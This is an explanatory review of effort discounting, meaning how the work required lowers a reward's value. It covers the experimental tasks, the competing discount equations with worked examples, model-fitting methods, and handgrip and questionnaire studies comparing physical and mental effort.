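# Effort discounting: how required effort lowers the value of a reward, and what the brain data show

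## Effort discount curves and how they are fitted

Effort discounting is the fall in a reward's subjective value as the effort required to get it rises. Subjective value is what an offer is worth to the chooser once its drawbacks are counted, in units of the reward. If someone finds £7 for no effort and £10 for climbing twenty flights of stairs equally attractive, the climb reduces the value of the £10 offer by £3, to £7. Psychologists, economists and neuroscientists measure this loss in people and other animals, using physical work such as squeezing a handle or climbing a barrier, and mental work such as holding letters in memory. Clinicians are interested because people with depression, or with apathy (a lasting reduction in motivation and goal-directed behaviour), often do less to obtain things. The size of the loss also matters when inferring what people want from what they do, since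 a refused offer may mean that the reward was unwelcome or that the work was too hard.

Much of the research concerns the brain, often dopamine and the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC). Dopamine is a chemical messenger that neurons deep in the midbrain release into many other regions, including those that govern movement and motivation. Experimenters can raise or lower its action with drugs to test whether it affects the value of the reward, the burden of the work, or both. The ACC lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobe and has strong connections to the motor system. Researchers link it to weighing effort against reward, and they study it through recordings, brain scans and the effects of damage.

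### From a law to a price

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull stated an old intuition as a "law of less work". If two courses of action have led to the same reward equally well and equally often, an organism will gradually learn to take the less laborious one. Solomon (1948) reviewed the early research and pointed out that all responses involve work, so effort is a factor in almost every stimulus-response experiment.

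Hull had physical work in mind. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, tested whether the law also holds for mental work. Their 43 participants drew cards from two decks, 500 times in all. Depending on the colour of the number on each card, they judged either whether it was below five or whether it was even. The colour matched that of the previous card 90% of the time in one deck and 10% of the time in the other, so the second deck required frequent switching between the two questions. Participants chose the easier deck on 68% of draws, although they believed the session would last an hour whatever they chose. The preference also appeared among the twelve who denied noticing any difference between the decks.

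Because both decks paid the same, the 68% shows which one people preferred, but not how much extra money would have persuaded them to choose the harder one. To measure that amount, researchers borrowed methods from the older study of delay discounting, which is how waiting lowers a reward's value. Escobar and Mitchell (2025), in *A systematic review of effort discounting research in humans*, found 71 human studies that had measured effort in this way, the earliest from 1999.

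Nearly all of this work assumes that effort only lowers a reward's value. Białaszek, Marcowski and Mizak (2022) stress in *Everything comes at a price* that this is a simplification, because effort sometimes adds value.

### The two standard tasks

In the more common design, a person chooses between a small reward for no work and a larger reward for hard work. The experimenter adjusts one of the two amounts until the person has no preference, a procedure called titration. The result is an indifference point, which is the effortless reward that the person values as much as the larger, effortful one.

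Białaszek, Marcowski and Ostaszewski (2017), in *Physical and cognitive effort discounting across different reward magnitudes*, measured indifference points with a paper questionnaire given to 114 participants. On one page, each row offered a choice between 80 Polish złoty for squeezing a gripping device 90 times and a sum of money for no effort. The free amount fell from row to row, from 80 to 79, 77, 74, 71 and eventually zero. A participant who took the free money down to 56 złoty, then chose the squeezing when the free amount fell to 53, had an indifference point of about 56. Other pages varied the number of squeezes from 30 to 150, raised the reward to 400 or 3,000 złoty, or replaced the squeezing with sums. The rewards and the work were hypothetical, but each participant first did 20 real squeezes and five real sums to learn what the tasks involved. The money for effort always came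 after 30 minutes, and the free money came at once. Because the delay was constant, more effort did not mean a longer wait, but the indifference point still reflects the half-hour delay as well as the effort.

In *Behavioral Modeling of Human Choices Reveals Dissociable Effects of Physical Effort*, Klein-Flügge, Kennerley and colleagues (2015) used real force in the second of their two experiments, and adjusted the reward for the effortful option instead of the no-effort one. The no-effort option paid 40 pence in one block and £2 in the next. The effortful option required a 12-second grip at one of six force levels. Its reward rose after a refusal and fell after an acceptance, in steps that began at 8 pence in the 40-pence block. Sixteen choices at each force level were enough to find the reward at which the person chose each option half the time. People who chose the no-effort option also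 had to wait 12 seconds, so the two options did not differ in delay.

A grip that is easy for one person may be impossible for another. Experimenters therefore measure each participant's strongest squeeze, called the maximum voluntary contraction (MVC), and set the force levels as percentages of it. Escobar and Mitchell point out that a participant who guesses the purpose of the calibration can squeeze less hard, which makes every later grip easier. Fatigue is another worry, because the same force takes more effort at the end of a session than at the start. To limit fatigue, Klein-Flügge and colleagues required the grip on only 15% of trials in this experiment. These trials were chosen unpredictably, so any decision might count.

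In the accept-or-refuse task, the person sees one offer at a time, with one reward and one effort level, and accepts or refuses it. Every reward is paired with every effort level, so four rewards and four forces, say 20, 40, 60 and 80% of MVC, give sixteen offers. The experimenter presents each offer several times and records the acceptance rates in a grid. For each force, the reward at which acceptance passes one half is roughly the reward needed to offset that force, provided that refusing is worth nothing to the person. Reward and effort must vary independently because, if harder offers always paid more, a person who loved money and a person who did not mind work could produce the same acceptance rates.

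Titration concentrates trials near the indifference point, so it measures a few values precisely. The grid covers the whole range of offers more coarsely. It includes easy, generous offers that almost anyone should accept, and refusals of these help reveal a general reluctance to work. Escobar and Mitchell left out studies that reported only acceptance rates, because these provide no indifference points to compare, so their count of 71 understates the size of the field.

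### The equations

A discount function is an equation that gives subjective value from reward size and effort. Three of them carry most of the argument about effort:

Linear: SV = A − lE

Hyperbolic: SV = A / (1 + lE)

Parabolic: SV = A − lE²

SV is the subjective value of the offer, A is the amount of the reward, and E is the effort required, scaled here from 0 (no effort) to 1 (the maximum). The constant l sets how steeply value falls as effort rises. The analyst estimates l from a person's choices, and Białaszek and colleagues suggest reading it as a "laziness" index. The size of l can be interpreted only within its equation, because l is an amount of reward in the linear and parabolic equations but a number without units in the hyperbolic equation.

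On the linear curve, each added unit of effort lowers the reward's value by the same amount. On the hyperbolic curve, which came from research on delay, the first units of effort lower the value most and later ones lower it less. Hartmann, Hager and colleagues (2013), in *Parabolic discounting of monetary rewards by physical effort*, proposed the parabolic curve, on which light effort barely lowers the value and each further unit lowers it more than the last. When l is positive, the parabolic equation makes value fall from the start, but so slowly that a coarse measurement could miss it. This contradicts Escobar and Mitchell's description of the model as one in which value may rise or stay constant at low effort.

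Klein-Flügge and colleagues added a sigmoidal curve, in which value hardly changes at low effort, drops steeply around a turning point, and then levels off towards zero. Its two constants set the steepness and the position of the turning point. They made the tail flat because efforts beyond a person's reach probably all seem alike, so making an impossible task harder should change little. They present this feature as plausible but still in need of testing.

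The same effort discount curve can be called concave or convex, depending on whether the graph shows value or cost. Hartmann and colleagues call the parabolic curve concave, which is correct for a graph of value, where the line falls slowly at first and then steeply. But many researchers plot the cost, which is the reward minus the value, and this flips the curve. *What makes a reach movement effortful*, an article on arm movements, therefore describes the lower part of Klein-Flügge and colleagues' curve as "convex", though Klein-Flügge and colleagues call it concave. A concave value curve and a convex cost curve both mean an accelerating cost, where each added unit of effort lowers the value more than the last. A convex value curve, such as the hyperbolic one, means a decelerating cost.

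### One measurement, three curves

Suppose a reward of 10 is worth 8 to someone at half of maximum effort. This one indifference point fixes the constant l in each equation, which then determines the reward's value at every other level of effort. On the linear curve, 10 − 0.5l = 8 gives l = 4. On the hyperbolic curve, 10 / (1 + 0.5l) = 8 gives l = 0.5. On the parabolic curve, 10 − 0.25l = 8 gives l = 8.

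| Curve | l | Value at a quarter of maximum | Value at half | Value at maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.5 | 8.89 | 8 | 6.67 |
| Parabolic | 8 | 9.5 | 8 | 2 |

Curves that agree at the effort level where someone measured them can differ widely at other levels. Suppose this person can have 5 for no effort or 10 for maximum effort. Working for the 10 is worth 6 on the linear curve and 6.67 on the hyperbolic curve, so on either curve the person should work. On the parabolic curve it is worth only 2, so the person should take the 5. The predictions reverse if the choice is between 9.2 for no effort and 10 for a quarter of the maximum effort. Working is then worth 9.5 on the parabolic curve but less than 9.2 on the other two. The same person, if their effort cost accelerates, therefore looks lazy in a test made of hard tasks and industrious in a test made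 of light ones.

The table also indicates that experimenters should include high effort levels if they want to tell the three equations apart. At a quarter of maximum effort, the linear and hyperbolic values differ by 0.11, about 1% of the reward. The questionnaire used by Białaszek and colleagues moved mostly in steps of 3 złoty on a reward of 80, nearly 4%, so it would miss a gap that small. At maximum effort, the parabolic value is 4 units below the linear one, a difference that even a crude measurement would detect. A study limited to light and moderate effort may therefore find that all three equations fit tolerably well.

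The fitted constant also depends on the scale of E. In their first experiment, Klein-Flügge and colleagues defined 100% effort as 80% of MVC. The same person's constant would be different if E ran to the true maximum. Some researchers avoid force units altogether. *Using metabolic energy to quantify the subjective value of physical effort* reports effort in joules, based on an analysis of the air that participants breathed out.

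### Subtracting an amount or removing a share

Apart from their curvature, the equations differ in whether the value lost to effort depends on the size of the reward. The linear and parabolic equations are additive, meaning that a given effort subtracts the same amount from any reward. The hyperbolic and sigmoidal equations are multiplicative, meaning that a given effort removes the same fraction of any reward. Suppose the reward in the worked example doubles to 20 and the effort stays at half of maximum. The additive curves still subtract 2, so the offer is worth 18. The hyperbolic curve again removes a fifth, so the offer is worth 16.

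Data from a single reward size cannot show whether effort subtracts a fixed amount from a reward's value (an additive model) or removes a fixed share of it (a multiplicative model). If a person is indifferent between 40 pence for no effort and 50 pence for a certain grip, the grip may have subtracted 10 pence or removed a fifth. If the free reward is raised to £2, the grip option must pay £2.10 to match it under the additive model and £2.50 under the multiplicative one. According to Escobar and Mitchell, most studies that varied the amount found that larger rewards lose a smaller share of their value. The additive model produces this pattern automatically, but the multiplicative model with one fixed l does not. An analyst can make the multiplicative model fit by estimating a separate l for each reward size, as Białaszek and colleagues did in all their models.

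The shape of the cost curve is easy to confuse with the way cost is combined with reward, because the usual parabolic equation is additive and the usual hyperbolic one is multiplicative. The two features can vary independently. The equation SV = A(1 − lE²) has an accelerating cost that removes a share of the reward, and a decelerating cost could be written to subtract an amount instead. When the usual parabolic equation fits better than the usual hyperbolic one, the reason may therefore be the shape, the subtraction, or both. Klein-Flügge and colleagues left open which kind of cost applies to effort.

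When an offer is very hard, an additive effort cost can exceed the reward and make the offer's value negative, which implies that the person would pay to avoid the task. Hyperbolic discounting only brings the value closer to zero.

### From values to choices

People do not always take the option that is worth more to them, least of all when two options are close. Researchers therefore add a choice rule, usually a logistic one, that turns a difference in value into a probability:

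P(choose option 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V₁ − V₂)))

V₁ and V₂ are the subjective values of the two options, e is the base of natural logarithms (about 2.718), and β sets how sharply choice follows value. When the values are equal, the probability of choosing either option is one half, whatever β is. If option 1 is worth one unit more than option 2, the person chooses it 99% of the time when β = 5, about 73% when β = 1, and only 55% when β = 0.2. A low β means high choice noise, which is when choices follow subjective value inconsistently. Klein-Flügge and colleagues call β the temperature, which can mislead readers from other fields, where a high temperature usually means more randomness.

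Noisy choices can look like willingness to work. The parabolic chooser in the earlier example can take 5 for no effort or 10 for maximum effort, which is worth 2 after discounting. With β = 1, this person chooses the work about 5% of the time. With β = 0.2, they choose it about 35% of the time, even though the effort lowers the reward's value by the same amount. An analyst who estimates l without β, or who only counts hard choices, would wrongly conclude that the noisier person is more willing to work.

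For the accept-or-refuse task, analysts often put reward and effort into the rule directly:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + rA − cE)))

Here r is reward sensitivity, c is effort sensitivity, and b is acceptance bias, a tendency to accept or refuse effortful offers regardless of their reward and effort. Studies of patients with apathy or depression report their results using these parameters. If value follows the linear curve and refusing has zero value, r equals β and c equals β times l, so l is the ratio of effort sensitivity to reward sensitivity. An increase in noise alone shrinks both sensitivities by the same proportion and does not change l. To model a discount that grows faster as effort rises, the analyst replaces E with E².

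People turn down hard offers most of the time, and a hyperbolic model can fit this only with a bias against working or a positive value for rest. Hyperbolic values are always above zero, so without either term the choice rule gives every offer, however hard, at least a 50% chance of acceptance.

### Estimating the constants and comparing the curves

Researchers have fitted discount curves to data in two ways. Białaszek and colleagues reduced each page of the questionnaire to an indifference point, then fitted the curve to those points by least squares. In their first experiment, Klein-Flügge and colleagues fitted the curve directly to the person's 200 individual choices, estimating the values of l and β that best explained them, given prior expectations about both. The second method uses every choice and estimates the noise in those choices along with the effect of effort on value. Escobar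 and Mitchell note that nobody has examined whether the same curve fits best under both methods.

Deciding between curves takes more than seeing which passes nearest to the data. The traditional measure, R², is the share of the variation in the indifference points that the curve explains. It tends to be low for people who discount little, because their points hardly vary and leave little to explain, and it takes no account of how many constants a curve has. A curve with two constants can bend to fit accidents in the data. Białaszek and colleagues therefore also used criteria that charge for each constant. With n indifference points, p constants and a summed squared error SSE, the Bayesian Information Criterion is

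BIC = n ln(SSE/n) + p ln(n)

and the curve with the lowest total wins. Their other measure, the corrected Akaike criterion, replaces the last term with 2p + 2p(p + 1)/(n − p − 1). For a curve through five points, a second constant costs 1.6 under the first criterion and 6.7 under the corrected Akaike criterion. With so few points, the choice of criterion can settle whether a sigmoid beats a parabola.

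Researchers can select only from the curves they compare. Escobar and Mitchell found 22 studies that compared two or more equations, and all 22 included the hyperbolic one. Studies that compared only two most often paired it with the exponential, SV = Ae^(−lE), in which each unit of effort removes the same fraction of the remaining value. Both curves describe a decelerating cost, so a study that compares only these two will report a decelerating cost even if every participant's cost accelerates.

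The offers can be just as limiting, because a choice that two curves both predict does not help tell them apart. To avoid this problem, Klein-Flügge and colleagues ran simulations before testing anyone. They simulated choosers with hyperbolic, linear and concave value curves, nine of each from shallow to steep, and kept the pairs of offers on which choosers with different curves would decide differently.

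## Squeezing a handgrip for money: which curve fits physical force

Early studies of effort discounting used an equation from research on waiting. A delayed reward loses value hyperbolically, so the first weeks of waiting lower its value most. Sugiwaka and Okouchi fitted the same equation to choices between hypothetical payments with and without work, and it explained 88% of the variance. They tried no other equation, as Białaszek and colleagues point out, so a different curve might have fit better.

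Prévost and colleagues (2010) compared two curves using a real handgrip. Talmi and Pine (2012) describe the task in *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes*. Participants saw a blurred erotic image, then chose between seeing it clearly for a low cost and seeing it clearly for longer at a higher cost. The cost was a wait on some trials and physical effort on others. The hyperbolic curve described both kinds of choice equally well, and it fit both better than the exponential curve did. But both curves have a decelerating cost, so the comparison did not test an accelerating one. Talmi and Pine add that every trial offered at least a small reward, which may have helped the hyperbolic curve. Hyperbolic values never fall below zero, a limit that would matter if the task had included offers of effort for no reward.

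Better evidence for a decelerating cost comes from monkeys. In *Is Working More Costly than Waiting in Monkeys?*, error rates rose in a straight line as the monkeys expected more work. The conclusion depends on assuming that errors are inversely proportional to the value of the reward. If they are, a straight line of errors implies a hyperbolic curve of value, whereas an accelerating cost would have bent the line upwards. Heavier workloads also took longer, so the analysis treated the cost of work as effort plus delay and subtracted the delay part. The pattern was still hyperbolic in the four monkeys that were sensitive to effort.

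### A third curve

Hartmann and colleagues had 24 people choose repeatedly between money for no effort and money for squeezing a handgrip, and added the parabolic curve to the comparison. According to Białaszek and colleagues, the parabolic curve explained over 99% of the variance in the group's median subjective values, compared with 93% for the linear curve and 87% for the hyperbolic curve. When participants were analyzed individually, the parabolic curve fitted best for 18, the linear curve for five and the hyperbolic curve for one.

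All three equations have a single constant, so extra parameters don't explain why one fits better than another. The gap between the parabolic and hyperbolic curves is hard to interpret because the parabolic curve subtracts an amount from the reward, while the hyperbolic curve removes a share of it. The parabolic and linear curves both subtract an amount and differ only in whether the cost accelerates. The gap between 99% for the parabolic curve and 93% for the linear curve is therefore the clearest sign of acceleration in this study, though it is small and comes from medians, which smooth out individual differences.

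The individual results are weaker than they look because Hartmann and colleagues used the constant fitted to the group instead of estimating one for each person. Someone who minded effort much more or much less than average would then match whichever of the three fixed curves ran closest to their choices, and that could depend more on the curve's height than on its bend.

### Effort and delay in the same people

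Klein-Flügge and colleagues had several reasons to doubt that effort lowers a reward's value in the same way as delay. People are poor at telling light forces apart, and earlier research had found that the sense of effort grows as a power function of force. When the exponent of such a function is above one, each added unit of force adds more felt effort than the last. If the exponent were 2, going from 60% to 80% of maximum force would add more than twice as much felt effort as going from 20% to 40%. Klein-Flügge and colleagues also suggest that physiology may contribute to this pattern, though they did not test the link. Muscles produce more force partly because the nerve cells that drive them fire faster, and this firing rate changes little at low forces and more at high ones.

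The analysis of the first experiment included 23 of the 28 people recruited. Each person came in twice, about ten days apart. In one session they made 200 choices between two handgrip squeezes that paid different amounts, up to 75 pence. In the other they made the same 200 choices, but with pounds instead of pence and a delay of 0 to 75 weeks instead of grip force. A number showed the reward and the height of a bar showed the force or delay, so the two sessions looked alike on the screen. The computer picked 30% of the grip trials at random for participants to carry out, and they earned money only on those. For the delay session, they received the outcome of one choice by a bank transfer dated to match the delay.

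Every grip lasted 12 seconds, whatever its force. In many other tasks, including those that require rats to press a lever many times, more work also takes more time, so the experimenter could mistake a loss of value caused by delay for one caused by effort. With a fixed duration, a harder grip delays the money no more than an easy one. The grips also had to be fairly long, because in pilot sessions with much shorter ones, participants often ignored the force and took the larger sum.

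In most of these choices both options required some effort, which helps distinguish the curves. Talmi and Pine note that if effort lowers value the way delay does, adding the same amount of effort to both options should make people more willing to choose the larger, more effortful reward. If each additional unit of effort lowers value more than the last, they should become less willing. The chooser from the earlier worked example values a reward of 10 at 8 when it requires half of maximum effort. This chooser might first choose between 9.2 for no effort and 10 for a fifth of maximum effort, then between the same rewards with half of maximum effort added to both options.

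| Curve | Value of 9.2 | Value of 10 | Value of 9.2 after the addition | Value of 10 after the addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | 9.20 | 9.09 | 7.36 | 7.41 |
| Parabolic | 9.20 | 9.68 | 7.20 | 6.08 |

On the hyperbolic curve, the person prefers the 9.2 at first and switches to the 10 once both options are hard. The parabolic curve gives the opposite switch, from the 10 to the 9.2.

### The sigmoidal equation

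In the notation used so far, the sigmoidal curve that Klein-Flügge and colleagues proposed is

SV = A × [1 − (1/(1 + e^(−k(E − p))) − 1/(1 + e^(kp))) × (1 + e^(−kp))]

The first fraction inside the brackets is an S-shaped curve that rises towards 1 as effort increases and passes one half when E equals p. Subtracting it from 1 gives a falling curve. The S-shaped curve is already slightly above zero at zero effort, so the second fraction removes that amount to let an effortless reward keep its full value. The last factor stretches the curve so that value approaches zero when effort is very high.

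The constant p is the turning point, the effort at which value falls fastest. Each added unit of effort lowers value by more and more up to p, then by less and less beyond it. The constant k sets how abrupt the fall is. When p is close to zero, almost the whole curve lies beyond the turning point and looks much like a hyperbolic one. The sigmoidal equation can therefore describe either shape, depending on the values of p and k that best fit the data.

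For effort, the average estimates were k = 10.49 and p = 0.70. With these values, a reward keeps 99% of its value at a quarter of the maximum effort used in the experiment, 89% at half, 37% at three quarters and 4% at the maximum. Few participants can have had exactly this curve, because the estimates of k varied so much that their average has a standard error of 4.28, even with 23 people.

### How the two curves did

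| | Choices predicted by sigmoidal | Choices predicted by hyperbolic | Mean log evidence, sigmoidal | Mean log evidence, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 84.0% | 76.6% | −95.3 | −130.6 |
| Delay | 70.9% | 71.0% | −159.2 | −156.4 |

The log evidence measures how probable a person's choices are under a model, after a deduction for complexity. Higher (less negative) values are better, and by convention a difference above 5 is very strong evidence. For effort, the average difference was 35.3 in favour of the sigmoidal curve. The sigmoidal curve had a larger deduction, 9.7 against 5.8, because it has an extra constant, but its closer fit far outweighed this. In the group analysis, which allows different people to follow different curves, Klein-Flügge and colleagues estimated that the sigmoidal curve was the better model for 96% of the population.

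The 7.4-point lead in predicted choices amounts to about 15 choices out of 200. The two curves make the same prediction for many pairs of offers, which limits how large the lead can be. Klein-Flügge and colleagues picked out fewer than 40 choices in which both efforts were light or both were heavy, where the curves disagree most. The sigmoidal curve correctly predicted 81.9% of these choices and the hyperbolic curve 69.4%.

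The result for delay is less certain. The hyperbolic curve did better in the formal comparison, by 2.8, but the two curves predicted almost the same number of choices. Participants were also less consistent about delay than about effort, perhaps because a bar is an unusual way to show a number of weeks. When fourteen of them repeated the delay session with the delays written in words, their choices became more predictable, up from 72% to 86%, and the hyperbolic curve again did better.

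Fitting the sigmoidal equation to both sessions gives a more direct contrast. For effort, 17 of the 23 participants had a turning point above 0.5, so the reward lost value at an increasing rate over more than half the range. For delay, 17 had a turning point below 0.3, so their curves were mostly convex. Because the same equation took opposite shapes in the two sessions, the difference between effort and delay does not depend on comparing equations with different numbers of constants.

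Klein-Flügge and colleagues checked several other explanations for why value fell faster as the required force increased. People squeezed slightly harder than they had to, and their force wavered more at high levels, but the curve kept its shape when the analysis used the force they would have produced instead of the force required. It also kept its shape when the analysis allowed for a second pound usually being worth less to people than the first. The choices showed no sign of fatigue, as participants took the harder option on 53% of trials in the first half of the session and 56% in the second. They also completed 97% of the grips, so it is unlikely that they avoided the hard ones mainly for fear of failing and losing the money.

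These results exclude three people who chose the lower-effort option on five trials or fewer. Excluding them was reasonable, since we can learn little from their choices about how effort lowers value. But it means the results describe people for whom these forces mattered at these rates of pay.

The experiment found no link between how much people disliked effort and how patient they were. None of the correlations between people's effort and delay constants exceeded 0.26 in size. But with 23 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.41 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate link.

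### Indifference points without a curve

The first experiment found the shape by fitting equations, and a poor set of equations could have misled it. In the second, Klein-Flügge and colleagues measured indifference points at six force levels, using the adjusting procedure described earlier, and looked at their shape directly. Fifteen people from the first experiment returned and 14 gave usable data, so this is a second method applied to some of the same people and not an independent replication. (The article is inconsistent about the middle two force levels, which are 35% and 50% of maximum in one place and 40% and 55% in another.)

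To judge the shape of each person's curve, the researchers divided the effortless reward by the effortful reward that the person valued equally. If someone values 80 pence for a grip the same as 40 pence for no effort, the grip halves the reward's value. They then drew a straight line from full value at zero effort to the value at the highest force, and called the curve concave if at least three of the five points in between lay above the line. By this test, 10 of the 14 participants had concave curves.

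The test is lenient. If people's true curves were straight lines, random error would put three or more of the five points above the line half the time, so seven of 14 people would pass by chance on average, and ten or more would pass about 9% of the time. The average number of points above the line is more convincing, at 3.64 out of five (standard error 0.20), compared with 2.5 expected by chance. Using ratios also made the test harder to pass under one important rival model. If each unit of force added the same number of pence to the price, the ratios would form a convex curve and most points would fall below the line.

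Effort reduced the value of the £2 reward by a smaller proportion than that of the 40-pence reward. The 40-pence block always came first, so practice could have contributed, but the difference was large and the discounting curve was concave in both blocks.

### What the experiments left open

Other equations can also describe an accelerating cost. In the first experiment, the parabolic curve and a power function, SV = A − lE^s, with the exponent s free to vary, both fit almost as well as the sigmoidal curve and clearly better than the hyperbolic one. Klein-Flügge and colleagues had chosen the offers to distinguish concave value curves from hyperbolic ones, and such offers are poor at distinguishing one concave curve from another.

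These curves differ mainly at the top of the range, where the sigmoidal one levels off and the other two keep falling. Klein-Flügge and colleagues report that about half the participants in the second experiment seemed to reach a turning point before their maximum force. However, they were describing the ratios, which can have a turning point even when the cost has none. Suppose a grip at a fraction E of maximum force has a parabolic cost of 40E² pence. The grip must then pay 40 + 40E² pence to match a free 40 pence, and the ratio of the free amount to the grip's payment is 1/(1 + E²). That ratio falls fastest at about 58% of maximum force and then begins to level off, although each added unit of force still costs more pence than the last. The flattening in the second experiment is therefore weak evidence for the sigmoidal curve.

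Testing the highest effort levels would require making the work harder without making failure more likely. Klein-Flügge and colleagues suggest using both hands, or the legs. They expect that at some point people would pay to avoid the work, which their equation does not allow because its values never fall below zero. They guess that a better equation would go negative and still level off.

The experiments also did not settle whether effort subtracts a fixed amount from the reward or removes a share of it. On a subtractive model, raising the pay for a grip by £1 adds £1 to its value however heavy the grip. If heavy grips remove half the value, the raise adds only 50 pence, so people should respond less to money when the work is hard. Klein-Flügge and colleagues saw this in the first experiment, where the size of the reward affected choices less when both grips were heavy, though only 14 choices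 fell into the heavy group. The second experiment suggests a mixture. In the 40-pence block the offers for effortful grips went up to a median of 81 pence, and in the £2 block up to £2.93. Because the procedure converges on indifference, these offers give a rough idea of the price of the hardest grip, though they are not indifference points themselves. That price rose from about 41 pence to 93 pence, whereas it would have stayed at 41 pence if effort subtracted a fixed amount and risen to £2.05 if it removed a fixed share.

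Talmi and Pine recommend two tests of whether costs subtract from a reward's value. One is to see whether added cost changes how strongly people respond to reward, and the other is to offer costs with no reward, which should have negative value if costs subtract. In an experiment by Kurniawan and colleagues, reward and effort both influenced choices but did not interact, as a subtractive cost predicts. However, Talmi and Pine warn that the analysis looked only for a linear interaction. Assumptions about the value of money can also affect the first test. When Park and colleagues offered people small sums for accepting pain, pain at first seemed to reduce the effect of money on choices. The evidence for this in people's choices disappeared once the model allowed each extra cent to be worth slightly less than the one before.

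### Other handgrip results, and work that takes time

Other experiments mostly agree that, at light and moderate forces, each increase in force lowers a reward's value more than the one before, but they differ about what happens near the maximum. *What makes a reach movement effortful* contrasts the levelling-off that Klein-Flügge and colleagues found with the result of a similar task by Burke and colleagues, which combined effort with risk and found that value fell sharply close to maximum force. The scales may partly explain this conflict, because the scale in Klein-Flügge and colleagues' first experiment stopped at 80% of a person's strongest squeeze, below the region where Burke and colleagues found the sharp fall. Białaszek and colleagues, who varied the number of squeezes in a hypothetical questionnaire, also found that a concave power function fitted best overall.

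*Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying subjective valuation of effort costs*, a brain-scanning study of 34 people, likewise concluded that neither delay nor the chance of failure could explain its results on physical and mental effort.

Outside the laboratory, more work usually means a longer wait, so the observed curve may combine the effects of both. Klein-Flügge and colleagues suggest that this could explain why a straight line seems to fit tasks in which animals press a lever repeatedly. Each extra press adds effort, which lowers the reward's value by increasing amounts, and delay, which lowers it by decreasing amounts, so the two curves could roughly average out to a line. They did not test the idea, but it would also help reconcile the hyperbolic result in monkeys with the handgrip results if subtracting the delay had not removed all of its effect.

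Time can also change how much people mind the work itself. In one experiment in *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior*, 43 people chose between tasks that differed in effort and in how far off the deadline was. They preferred less effort and preferred to do the work later. Delaying the work therefore makes an offer more attractive, which is the opposite of what delaying the reward does. If both delays vary with effort in an experiment, researchers cannot work out the shape of the effort-discounting curve from choices alone.

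## Stairs, reading and memory tasks: whether one curve fits other kinds of effort

Handgrip tasks are unusually convenient for measuring a discount curve because experimenters can measure force in physical units and make a hard squeeze last as long as an easy one. Most other tasks lack at least one of these advantages. Reading difficulty, for example, has no standard unit, and reading more pages takes longer. This makes it harder to find out whether climbing stairs, doing sums or keeping letters in mind follows the pattern people showed for grip force, in which each equal increase in force lowered the reward's value by more than the last.

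### What researchers have counted as effort

The 71 studies that Escobar and Mitchell reviewed contain 78 definitions of effort. Of these, 39 involve physical work, 38 involve mental work and one involves emotional effort, for which participants imagined tasks that would leave them in a depressed mood. The most common physical measure is grip force, used in 17 studies. Others include the number of words typed or floors climbed and the time spent walking. The most common mental measure, used in 16 studies, is a memory task called the N-back. Others include following speech through background noise.

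Nobody has put these kinds of work on a common scale, such as energy used or unpleasantness. In one experiment in the review, people discounted rewards more steeply for climbing floors than for pedalling a bike. They may dislike stairs more, or the stair-climbing levels may have involved more work.

In a questionnaire by Ostaszewski, Bąbel and Swebodziński, people imagined climbing to the 3rd, 10th, 40th or 100th floor, or reading and presenting 10, 100, 300 or 600 pages. Białaszek and colleagues report that the hyperbolic curve explained 88% to 97% of the variance. But reading 600 pages can take days, and waiting also lowers a reward's value hyperbolically, so the good fit is weak evidence about effort itself.

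Of the 71 studies, 37 fitted at least one discount equation, using ten different equations in total. The hyperbolic equation was the most common, followed by the parabolic. Nine of the 22 studies that compared equations favoured the hyperbolic, but four of those nine had not tested any curve in which value falls faster as effort increases. Only four studies compared equations for both physical and mental effort. Two found that the same equation fitted both kinds best, and the other two found that different equations did.

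### Squeezes and sums on one questionnaire

Białaszek and colleagues ran one of those four studies, using hypothetical grip squeezes and hypothetical sums. They fitted the hyperbolic, exponential and parabolic equations, which have one constant, and four equations with a second constant, s:

Myerson and Green: SV = A / (1 + lE)^s

Rachlin: SV = A / (1 + lE^s)

Exponential with a floor: SV = (A − s)e^(−lE) + s

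Power: SV = A − lE^s

In the power equation, the exponent s determines how the curve bends. The curve is a straight line when s is 1 and a parabola when s is 2. If s is above 1, each added unit of effort lowers the reward's value by more than the one before, and if s is below 1, by less. The power equation can therefore fit the data best even when the loss of value doesn't accelerate.

Judging by the size of the fitted constants, the researchers expressed each value as a fraction of the reward. They also estimated separate constants for each reward size, so the parabolic and hyperbolic curves differ here only in shape, unlike in Hartmann and colleagues' handgrip comparison.

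Among the equations with one constant, the exponential explained the most variance in individual data, with a median of 74% for squeezes and 72% for sums. The parabolic explained 55% and 59%. Among the equations with two constants, the power equation explained the most, at 92% and 93%. It also had the lowest total on both information criteria across all 114 participants.

The results for individuals are less clear. By the Bayesian criterion, the power equation was best for 64 people on squeezes and 60 on sums. By the corrected Akaike criterion, which penalises a second constant more heavily here, the parabolic equation was best for the most people (35 on squeezes and 34 on sums), followed by the exponential (31 and 33). This means that almost as many people were best described by a curve in which value falls more and more slowly as effort rises as by one in which it falls faster and faster.

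A bigger problem is that many of the fitted exponents conflict with Białaszek and colleagues' conclusion that effort discounting is concave. For squeezes, the median exponent, s, was 0.74 when the reward was 80 złoty, 0.85 at 400 złoty and 1.24 at 3,000 złoty. The medians for sums were nearly the same. So for the two smaller rewards, at least half of the fitted curves were decelerating, meaning that each added unit of effort lowered the reward's value by less than the one before. The researchers attribute the low medians to skewed estimates and note that the mean exponents are all above 1. But a few very large exponents can raise a mean above 1 even when most people's curves decelerate.

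Their conclusion fits the group better than the individuals. When they fitted the power equation to the group's median indifference points, every exponent was above 1, meaning that the loss of value accelerated as effort increased. Medians can exaggerate this acceleration, because a median doesn't fall until at least half the participants have begun to discount. Some of the acceleration is probably real, since for 71% of participants, at least one reward size lost no value at the lightest workload. That is hard to reconcile with a curve that falls fastest at the start, unless those people did not mind the work at any level.

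### Why larger rewards lose a smaller share

In both tasks, larger rewards lost a smaller fraction of their value, a pattern called the amount effect. The power curves for the group's medians, which explain 99% of the variance, imply these losses for the heaviest workload:

| Reward | Loss for 150 squeezes | Loss for 150 sums |
|---|---|---|
| 80 złoty | 32 złoty (40%) | 43 złoty (53%) |
| 400 złoty | 74 złoty (19%) | 149 złoty (37%) |
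| 3,000 złoty | 273 złoty (9%) | 570 złoty (19%) |

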